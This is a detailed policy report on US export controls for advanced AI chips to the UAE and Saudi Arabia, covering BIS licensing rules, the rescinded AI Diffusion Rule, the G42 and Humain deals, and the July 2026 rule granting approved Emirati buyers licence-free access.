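# Political conditions on US AI chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

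## How US chip export controls work and what they are said to protect

The United States decides who may buy the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and since 2023 its controls have covered the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both states are building large data centres and have extensive commercial ties with China. Washington has used its power over the chips to ask them to guard the hardware and report on it, keep their distance from Chinese technology companies, invest in the United States and, most recently, provide support in war. Supporters of limits on computing power also argue that such limits make AI safer for everyone. The Gulf cases cast doubt on that argument, because a government that chooses buyers by their foreign policy may be pursuing goals other than safety.

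Here, "alignment" means that a state sides with Washington or Beijing. It does not refer to the alignment of AI systems with human aims, the more common meaning in writing about AI.

### Chips, licences and country groups

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or its newer Blackwell series. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, defines the category mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Under the thresholds in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a chip belongs to the top controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least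 1,600 and its performance per unit of chip area is high enough.

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the United States needs a legal basis for controlling goods that may never enter the country. The foreign direct product rule provides that basis. The legal alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the rule extends US controls to certain goods that foreign manufacturers produce directly from controlled American technology or software. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print circuits, and producers of leading chips can hardly make them without American technology at some stage.

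An export licence is BIS's permission to ship to a named buyer, and BIS can attach conditions to it. An exporter can ship without a licence if none is required or if the shipment meets the published terms of a licence exception. When a licence is necessary, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case judgement. The buyer must wait for BIS's decision even under a presumption of approval.

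How the rules treat a country depends largely on which country groups it is in. Group A holds close partners and members of various non-proliferation arrangements, and countries in its subgroup A:5 qualify for some of the most generous licence exceptions. Group D lists countries of concern, with subgroups that include D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several groups at once. Until July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026), the UAE was in group B, which made it eligible for some licence exceptions, but also in D:3 and D:4, which ruled out others.

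### The rules that reached the Gulf

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed its first advanced-chip controls at China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) created control categories for high-performance chips and the computers that contain them, required a licence to send them to China, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. The new requirement did not cover shipments to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

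In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. This covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which were both in D:4. JD Supra's legal summary, *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, describes the added countries as presenting a heightened risk of diversion to China and gives the UAE as its example. However, D:4 is a missile-technology list that BIS reused, so being on it did not mean BIS had found that a country allowed AI chips to be diverted.

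The default licensing policy was also much more favorable for the Gulf than for China. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for destinations outside D:5 and Macau, but withheld it from any buyer headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in one of those places. On paper, a Gulf company without a Chinese parent could expect approval, but it still had to apply for a license, which gave Washington an opportunity to set conditions.

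In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration replaced this patchwork with a worldwide requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule. Commentators describe it in three tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally obtain chips without a licence once they had certified compliance with certain terms.
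- Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of D:5, for which the existing strict rules continued.
- Tier 2 was everyone else, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts it. The UAE was in it too.

Each Tier 2 country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which Rhodium Group equates to roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval up to that cap and refuse applications beyond it. A government could get up to double the allocation by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips.

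Data-centre operators that passed a security review had a separate allowance, which did not count against the national cap. By 2027 a single approved company could have installed 5.064 billion TPP in one country, or about 320,000 H100s at the same conversion, which is more than six times the national cap. Several approved companies could have operated in the same country. A Tier 2 buyer that wanted large quantities therefore had to meet security standards, though meeting them could not move its country into Tier 1.

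Exporters never had to comply with the caps, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. In July 2026 the worldwide requirement was still in the printed regulations, but according to that month's Federal Register notice, BIS was enforcing it only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 (except those also in A:5 or A:6) and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. This is close to the 2023 coverage, so the rescission removed the caps but left the licence requirement for the Gulf in place.

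It also confused exporters. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips into a new part of the regulations, and exporters were unsure whether BIS had suspended it along with the rule's new requirements. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement had applied to Chinese-owned buyers throughout, wherever they operate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's data centre in Dubai therefore needs a licence just as one in Shanghai does. Six weeks later BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 but kept the chip licence requirement for buyers there that it had not approved.

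### Diversion, remote access and weight theft

Diversion is the transfer of chips to a buyer or country that was not authorised to have them. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls. The Bureau held that some risk remains even when the buyer has passed a review and the destination is an ally with strong export controls of its own. A licence can forbid resale, but regulators cannot tell from it where a chip is a year later. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls assume regulators can check end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Proposals for hardware verification try to fill this gap.

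A customer in another country can rent chips over a network and train a model on them without any hardware crossing a border. The Diffusion Rule restricted some of this remote access. Tier 1 companies that took chips under the licence exception had to certify that they would not rent out enough capacity to train a frontier model to companies from outside Tier 1. The rule did not restrict ordinary use of finished models over the internet. When BIS dropped the rule, it issued a policy statement on remote access. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that a licence may be necessary when there is "knowledge" that a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* adds that the concern extends to data centres whose customers come from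 D:5 countries. This test depends heavily on what the operator learns about its customers. For a Gulf data centre full of lawfully imported chips, that knowledge may matter more than any smuggling route.

Weight theft means copying a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips and several months, but copying their weights takes only ordinary computer equipment. Whoever holds a copy has the model and can more easily remove its safeguards. The Diffusion Rule therefore required a licence for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a presumption of denial outside Tier 1. BIS argued that a single leak could be permanent. The control has gone unenforced since May 2025, along with the rest of the rule, but the risk of theft remains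 wherever a developer stores its weights abroad to serve local customers.

### The two rationales

The national-security rationale for compute controls (any rules that limit who may obtain large amounts of AI computing power) is that they protect the controlling state's military and economic lead over rivals. The safety rationale is that they reduce catastrophic accidents, loss of control or misuse of AI, whoever causes them. A careful, well-run laboratory in a rival state is a problem under the national-security rationale but may not be one under the safety rationale, while the reverse is true of a careless laboratory in California.

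The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2022 rule on national-security grounds. It named only one country, China, and said the Chinese government was using or might use the chips to speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens without regard for human rights. It did not list accidents or loss of control over AI among its reasons. A year later, the Bureau wrote that China aimed to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

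Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can withhold hardware, regulators can count it, and few firms control the supply chain. They say these properties could help enforce, among other things, prohibitions on "reckless or malicious development or use". Developers in friendly countries can also be reckless, and one measure they discuss could bind developers of any nationality by giving several parties joint control over risky training runs. They do not claim that existing export controls do this. They also warn that compute governance can concentrate power, and say they disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

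Both rationales appear in the Diffusion Rule. On safety, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worried about non-experts who might build chemical or biological weapons with a model's help, and about terrorists as well as states. It quoted the statement in President Biden's October 2024 memorandum that "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent". It also expected that spreading the technology in stages would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the largest clusters and newest model weights spread everywhere. But BIS also named American technological leadership as a core interest. In its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the rule as keeping frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely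 allied countries.

Both rationales support much of what the rule did. Stolen model weights could help a terrorist group develop a weapon or give a rival's armed forces a model they could not have trained, and the same security measures protect against both. Delay also serves both rationales. BIS set the allowance for approved Tier 2 operators so that their clusters would trail the frontier by about twelve months, which would give safety researchers an extra year and American companies a year's lead.

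The rationales have different implications for domestic developers. An American company needs no export licence to train a model in Texas, even if it does so carelessly. That alone is weak evidence against the safety rationale, since export law deals with exports and a government could cover domestic risks by other means. The US partly did so through Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. As Ansari notes, the order was revoked in January 2025, the same month BIS published the Diffusion Rule, and the export controls lost that domestic counterpart.

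The rationales also lead to different policies on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H100. Some of the conditions are meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, which is a test of relative position. A policy based on safety would need some measure of how dangerous the use is, because a country that is well behind could still have an accident.

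### Alignment conditions and security terms

The conditions Washington puts on a sale also fall into two kinds. Alignment conditions, such as a demand that a Gulf company remove its Huawei equipment, concern the buyer's relations with other states. Security conditions concern how the buyer guards, uses and reports on the chips, and BIS could impose them on any buyer, regardless of its foreign policy. For instance, the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders required a buyer to notify BIS once it had received its yearly limit, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

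Some conditions are hard to classify this way. Data-centre operators that applied for approved status had to disclose their dealings with governments and armed forces in arms-embargoed countries. BIS asked all applicants for this information, which it needs to judge the risk of diversion. But if it refused an applicant because of the answer, it would be penalising the applicant for a foreign relationship, and an outsider could not easily tell whether it had based the decision on risk or loyalty.

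The choice of Tier 1 countries had the same ambiguity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave one criterion about security, which was that the government had taken measures against diversion. The other was an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the common national-security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its partners, which is close to a definition of political alignment. BIS described that ecosystem in terms of economic benefits instead when it explained, later in the same document, why the same 18 countries could receive model weights.

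## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to and what they received

Most of what the United States has asked of the UAE and Saudi Arabia is in company promises, in agreements the public knows mainly from press releases, and in the conditions of individual export licences, which BIS keeps confidential. Little of it is in the published rules. Governments and companies have announced the headline figures, but many of the details come from news reports citing unnamed officials.

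### G42, Huawei and Microsoft

The first deal was made through G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so G42's promises are close to being state commitments.

In early December 2023, about three weeks after BIS's licence requirement began to apply to the UAE, G42 announced that it would cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times (Confino, 2023). G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data-centre equipment, and buy American hardware instead. US officials had warned that China might be using the company for espionage. G42 also held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and had business ties with the Chinese biotech firm BGI Genomics.

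Xiao said that American officials and partners had left G42 little choice, but he also said that its Chinese partners were not leaders in AI. If he meant that, G42 lost less by breaking with them than it seemed to, because it already considered these suppliers second best.

The reward came from Microsoft, which announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers in the region.

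An Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement backs the investment. Despite its name, the agreement is between G42 and Microsoft, which drafted it in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. The US government was not formally a party to the deal, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* notes, although senior officials publicly endorsed it. US leverage over G42 therefore came mainly from the export licences that the partners would need later.

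Microsoft described the agreement as binding and said it covers compliance with American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, but did not detail what "responsible AI" requires. This is the only one of the Gulf deals whose official description mentions responsible development. The later announcements cover investment, diversion and American leadership.

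Bloomberg reporter Mackenzie Hawkins writes in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that G42's promise to divest from Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft's investment. Around the same time, G42 told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies.

G42 could stop buying Huawei servers and sell its shares in ByteDance while still running the Huawei servers it already had. There is good evidence that G42 made these promises, but much weaker evidence that it has removed all its Huawei equipment. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reports that some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would separate from China entirely, though the UAE repeatedly gave assurances that it would keep to the deal. In July 2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*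 (Just Security, 2026) still referred to G42's "reported ties to Huawei".

### The May 2025 framework

The second bargain was much larger, and this time the two governments made it themselves. On 15 May 2025, two days after his administration said it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, President Trump helped unveil an AI data-centre campus at an event in Abu Dhabi. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts (GW). Data-centre capacity is usually given as electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run.

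The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) sets out who does what. G42 builds the campus, starting with a 1 GW data centre, and American companies operate it. The computing power is reserved for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and the two governments are to strengthen the "know your customer" checks that decide who can use it. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit, the UAE also committed to:

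- invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE;
- bring its national-security regulations further into line with American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

The agreement supported an existing Emirati pledge, made that March, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

Customer checks and protections against diversion are security terms. The promise about national-security regulations is harder to classify because it could mean adopting good export controls or following American policy on China, and the fact sheet does not specify how much of each the UAE accepted. The data-centre commitment concerns UAE spending in the United States, so it is neither a security term nor an alignment condition.

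Neither release gives a number of chips. Most later accounts repeat a figure of 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year, which comes from unnamed people who spoke to Hawkins and colleagues during the negotiations. They said the arrangement would run to 2027, with a fifth of the chips going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story, also attributes the figure to sources. TechInformed later reported that the deal might be extended to 2030.

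The same people told Bloomberg that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the lifetime of the deal, around four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it. That estimate is consistent with the rule's limit of about 320,000 H100s for one approved company in one country. The new framework would allow far more chips than the old rule, but its security terms were less clear. The US government had published the Diffusion Rule's requirements in the Federal Register. After the May announcements, Just Security could not establish what security conditions would apply to the chips, who could use the data centres remotely, what information the US government would receive or how it could penalise violations.

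### Investment first, then licences

The framework did not release any chips by itself. Exporters still needed licences from BIS, and for about five months these did not come.

Money seems to have been one reason for the delay in approving Nvidia's chip exports to the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* relays a Wall Street Journal story that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its American investments before he approved Nvidia's licences. The delay reportedly frustrated Huang and several administration officials. The same story mentions security concerns about the UAE's ties with China, and accounts conflicted on whether Lutnick was causing the delay.

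In October 2025 BIS issued the first licences under the framework. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, to use in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). TechInformed reported that the approval followed an Emirati commitment to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. EnterpriseAM's *US greenlights some Nvidia AI chip sales to UAE* says the value of the chips would reportedly match Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure dollar for dollar.

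TechInformed and EnterpriseAM both draw on Bloomberg's reporting, so these accounts are less independent than they appear. But Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal both link the licences to investment, and the White House had announced a matching commitment in May. Investment probably affected when the chips were released, but it may not have been the only obstacle.

The May commitment requires the UAE to support as much data-centre capacity in the United States as it builds at home. This has some connection to the national-security rationale because it helps keep American capacity from falling behind. Dollar-for-dollar matching, by contrast, is closer to a price. A buyer could fully meet either condition while guarding its chips badly, and neither condition obviously affects whether someone trains or uses a model safely.

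G42 was building the campus but got nothing from the October licences. BIS had begun with American operators, which also faced conditions. Hawkins reports Smith as saying that Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions" for its own approvals. Starting with American companies would make sense if BIS was worried about who controlled the hardware, and it also suited American cloud companies commercially.

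On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300 was Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell product at the time. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not list. It said only that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance. It gave its purpose as promoting American AI dominance and technological leadership, and did not mention accidents or misuse.

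Hawkins found that the approvals followed months of negotiation, partly about China, and that the broader bilateral deals included terms against diversion to foreign adversaries. People familiar with the matter would not describe the specific conditions for G42 and Humain. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department to publish them so that chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what standard to meet. Publication would also help clarify what the controls are for, because outsiders cannot now tell whether BIS asked G42 mainly to guard its chips or mainly to stay away from Chinese companies.

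Just Security notes that the approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing does not show that the approvals were given in exchange for the investment, but the Commerce Department could more easily rebut that suspicion if it had published the standards that G42 met.

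By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, of unstated size, according to Just Security. That month the United States loosened its export controls on the UAE (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters), and approved buyers there no longer needed a licence for each purchase.

### Saudi Arabia's commitments

Saudi Arabia started later, and its initial terms were less detailed. When Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025, the kingdom committed to invest $600 billion in the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the visit lists a plan by DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company, to invest $20 billion in American AI data centres and energy infrastructure, as well as an arms package of nearly $142 billion. It does not specify a number of chips or any condition about China. Just Security put the Saudi side of the chip deal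 at around 1 GW of computing power, with an initial order of 18,000 Nvidia chips.

The buyer was Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, had launched that month. In late August, Humain was building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam, with an initial capacity of up to 100 megawatts (MW), but its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the announced chip purchase still depended on US approval, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025).

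Two months later Amin made the Huawei pledge in public, telling Bloomberg at an investment conference in Riyadh that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) describes the pledge as one of the detailed guarantees that Humain had given American officials in its bid for chips.

Humain's pledge is a milder alignment condition than G42's. Humain, a new company, promised not to start buying from Huawei, whereas G42 had to give up an existing supplier and sell investments. As reported, the pledge covers only Humain, so other Saudi companies and ministries could go on buying from Huawei without breaking it.

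Saudi Arabia and the United States agreed the rest of the bargain when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the visit says that he raised the Saudi investment commitment to almost $1 trillion. The two countries also signed an AI memorandum of understanding and a defence agreement, in which Saudi Arabia affirmed that it sees the United States as its primary strategic partner. According to the White House, the AI memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence.

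On 19 November the Saudi foreign minister and the US Secretary of State signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) reports that it covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications and infrastructure, and high-value investments. The published summaries do not make clear whether this is a separate document or the memorandum under another name. Neither summary mentions an obligation like the UAE's to match its data centres with ones in the United States.

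The Commerce Department approved Humain's chips the same day. Because the approval came alongside fighter jets, nuclear cooperation and an investment pledge, nobody outside the talks can say what Saudi Arabia gave specifically for the chips. US officials reportedly held back licences for the UAE until investments were final. In the Saudi case, the larger pledge and the approval came a day apart, which suggests a link but is much weaker evidence.

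### Humain's record to late 2026

Just Security found that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and that some government services were reportedly using them by summer 2026. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reported in August 2026 that a system built on AMD's MI355X chips was also running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* mentions several facilities with hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The November approval was for the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, so it may cover chips from other makers, but no public count shows how much of it Humain has used.

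Humain's plans have continued to grow despite the war with Iran. In September 2026 it was preparing for a possible share listing, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that Humain was also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and planning more than 6 GW of capacity in Saudi Arabia. Two months later it signed financing deals worth $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

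The firmest recent plan, which Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026, is smaller, at up to 84 MW of new capacity, or about 27,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the plan starts with Blackwell Ultra chips in the last quarter of 2026 and moves to Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027. An unnamed American customer is to have 50 MW, about 60 per cent of the total, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). As in the reported Emirati split, most of the new computing power would serve American companies, though it would be located in the Gulf.

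It is unclear whether Humain needs another licence for this expansion. The 27,000 chips are fewer than the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved, but Humain has already used some of that allowance. Each Vera Rubin chip would also presumably count for more than one GB300, because it is more powerful.

Saudi Arabia has not obtained the status that BIS gave the UAE in July 2026. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reported that the UAE was the first Arab country to enter group A:5. In July, Just Security expected Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to seek a similar arrangement, but did not report that Saudi Arabia had applied. It also thought that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel was unlikely to last.

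Both countries came under a new public condition in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Earlier limits on Chinese customers in the Gulf had been in the private terms of licences. The same document formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS had announced the rescission.

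Congress may add more conditions. In *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, Hancock (2026) writes that Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 gave lawmakers new grounds to push for several chip-control bills. She reports that Gulf governments were more immediately worried that Washington would approve exports more slowly. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the existing deals rest on agreements between governments and would probably survive the change at Nvidia.

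### What 35,000 chips amount to

The November 2025 approvals were worth a lot of money but were modest compared with what the two companies had sought. G42 was approved for 35,000 chips, which is 35 per cent of the 100,000 it was reportedly to receive each year. If G42 were to receive 100,000 a year from 2025 to 2027, the approval would cover 12 per cent of the 300,000 total.

On the day Humain received approval to import 35,000 chips, it announced a plan to buy 600,000 from Nvidia, which Just Security describes as a three-year figure. The approved chips are just under 6 per cent of that total, or 17.5 per cent of an average year's purchases. However, Humain planned to use the 600,000 in data centres in both Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Chips that stay in the United States need no export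 licence, so the approval covers a larger share of what Humain wants to import. The company did not say how many chips would go to each country.

Estimates of how much power these chips need vary. The Middle East Institute assumes roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts (kW) each. Just Security writes that 35,000 chips would fill a 100 MW data centre, or 350,000 per gigawatt. Humain's October plan for 27,000 GPUs in 84 MW implies about 321,000 per gigawatt.

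| Number of chips | Middle East Institute (2 kW each) | Just Security (about 2.9 kW) | Humain's plan (about 3.1 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000, approved for each company | 70 MW | 100 MW | 109 MW |
| 100,000, G42's reported yearly share | 200 MW | 286 MW | 311 MW |
| 600,000, Humain's announced plan | 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW | 1.9 GW |

The sources do not explain the difference. It is probably due partly to newer chips, which tend to draw more power, and partly to whether an estimate includes cooling and networking equipment. Just Security itself used the higher density in 2025, when it calculated that the 5 GW campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200s, an earlier Blackwell chip. Humain's ratio is probably the best guide to current purchases because it comes from a planned installation. At that ratio, three years of imports at 500,000 chips a year would need about 4.7 GW, nearly the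 whole capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus, compared with 3 GW at the Middle East Institute's ratio.

The campus is still far from that size. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that its first phase, two buildings with a capacity of 200 MW, was complete in December 2026. Filling the buildings would take between 64,000 and 100,000 chips. G42's whole allowance from November 2025 would cover between a third and just over half of that. The rest would have to come from American tenants with their own approvals or from purchases G42 has made since the July rule.

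## The July 2026 rule for approved buyers in the UAE

On 10 July 2026 BIS dropped its licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to certain buyers in the UAE. The same rule gave the country a much more favourable status under the export regulations. BIS did not seek public comment first. The rule, published in the Federal Register, names the approved buyers and gives the government's reasons, so outsiders can check this part of the Gulf bargain.

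### The new country group and the exception for chips

BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. This took the UAE out of a tier that includes China and Yemen and into one that includes India, South Korea and European states, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

For most controlled goods, the move makes more licence exceptions available. Before July, for instance, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a missile-controlled drone at an Emirati defence fair. The most valuable new exception is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets exporters ship many military, space and dual-use goods without an individual licence if they meet its terms and keep records. In the UAE, BIS limited STA to buyers it has approved. BIS expected the additional exceptions to reduce licence applications by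 only about 50 a year.

Moving the UAE to Country Group A:5 would by itself have let nearly everyone there buy AI chips without a licence. BIS was not enforcing the chip licence requirement for A:5 countries, except against Chinese-owned companies in them. A South Korean company without a Chinese parent, for example, needed no licence. BIS prevented this outcome in the UAE by keeping the requirement for that country specifically.

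It did so in two ways, as Baker McKenzie explains. For a second class of somewhat less powerful chips, BIS added the UAE by name to the regulation. For the top class, the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was still in the regulations, so BIS stated in the July rule's preamble that it would keep enforcing that requirement for the UAE. BIS deleted the requirement in November 2026. It described the country requirements it introduced then as additional to "the current license requirements for advanced semiconductors", which suggests that unapproved Emirati buyers still need a licence for the top class of chips. But its summary does not mention the UAE.

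BIS lifted the licence requirement on chips for the approved buyers on its list and kept it for everyone else in the UAE. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that approved buyers can receive chips without a licence or a licence exception. Some news coverage went further and, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, described military goods, satellites and advanced computing hardware as licence-free for the whole country. The law firm responds that the rule widens access to licence exceptions and does not remove licensing requirements, which is right about military goods and satellites but slightly too broad for chips.

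### Who is on the list

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA for other goods | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
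| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | n/a |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | No | No | n/a |

Core42 is G42's AI infrastructure business, so one corporate group holds every approval that BIS gave to Emirati companies. BIS approved more American companies, and their approvals are broader and remain in force unless BIS changes the rule.

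BIS does not explain why it excluded state-owned corporations. One likely reason is that the Emirati state owns many of the country's largest companies, so an approval for "the government" that included them would have covered much of the economy. With them excluded, BIS can still decide on each company separately.

In one sentence of the rule's preamble, BIS promises to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm, for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX still needs a licence for each export, and BIS could probably withdraw the promise without amending anything, because it is not in the regulation itself. BIS gave no reason for singling the company out. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule, and that MGX had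 used a stablecoin from a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment.

Any other company can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Within five more days, BIS must tell the company the result and, if it is approved, start adding it to the list. The rule gives the Defense Department no part in this decision, although some of its officials had doubted that G42 had broken with China.

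The criteria are loose. For STA, BIS will weigh American national-security and foreign-policy interests case by case, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". It lists no separate criteria for chips. BIS could therefore refuse an applicant with excellent security on foreign-policy grounds without departing from the rule.

### A ministry, G42 and an unlisted company

Suppose the UAE's health ministry orders 1,000 Nvidia GB300s for a data centre that it runs itself. The exporter must establish that the final recipient and all end users are on the list. If they are, it can ship without a licence, and neither this order nor later ones count against any cap. If the ministry hires a local company to run the servers, and that company counts as an end user, the exporter needs a licence, because BIS's approval of government agencies does not extend to their contractors.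 Hiring Oracle would avoid this problem, since Oracle is on the list.

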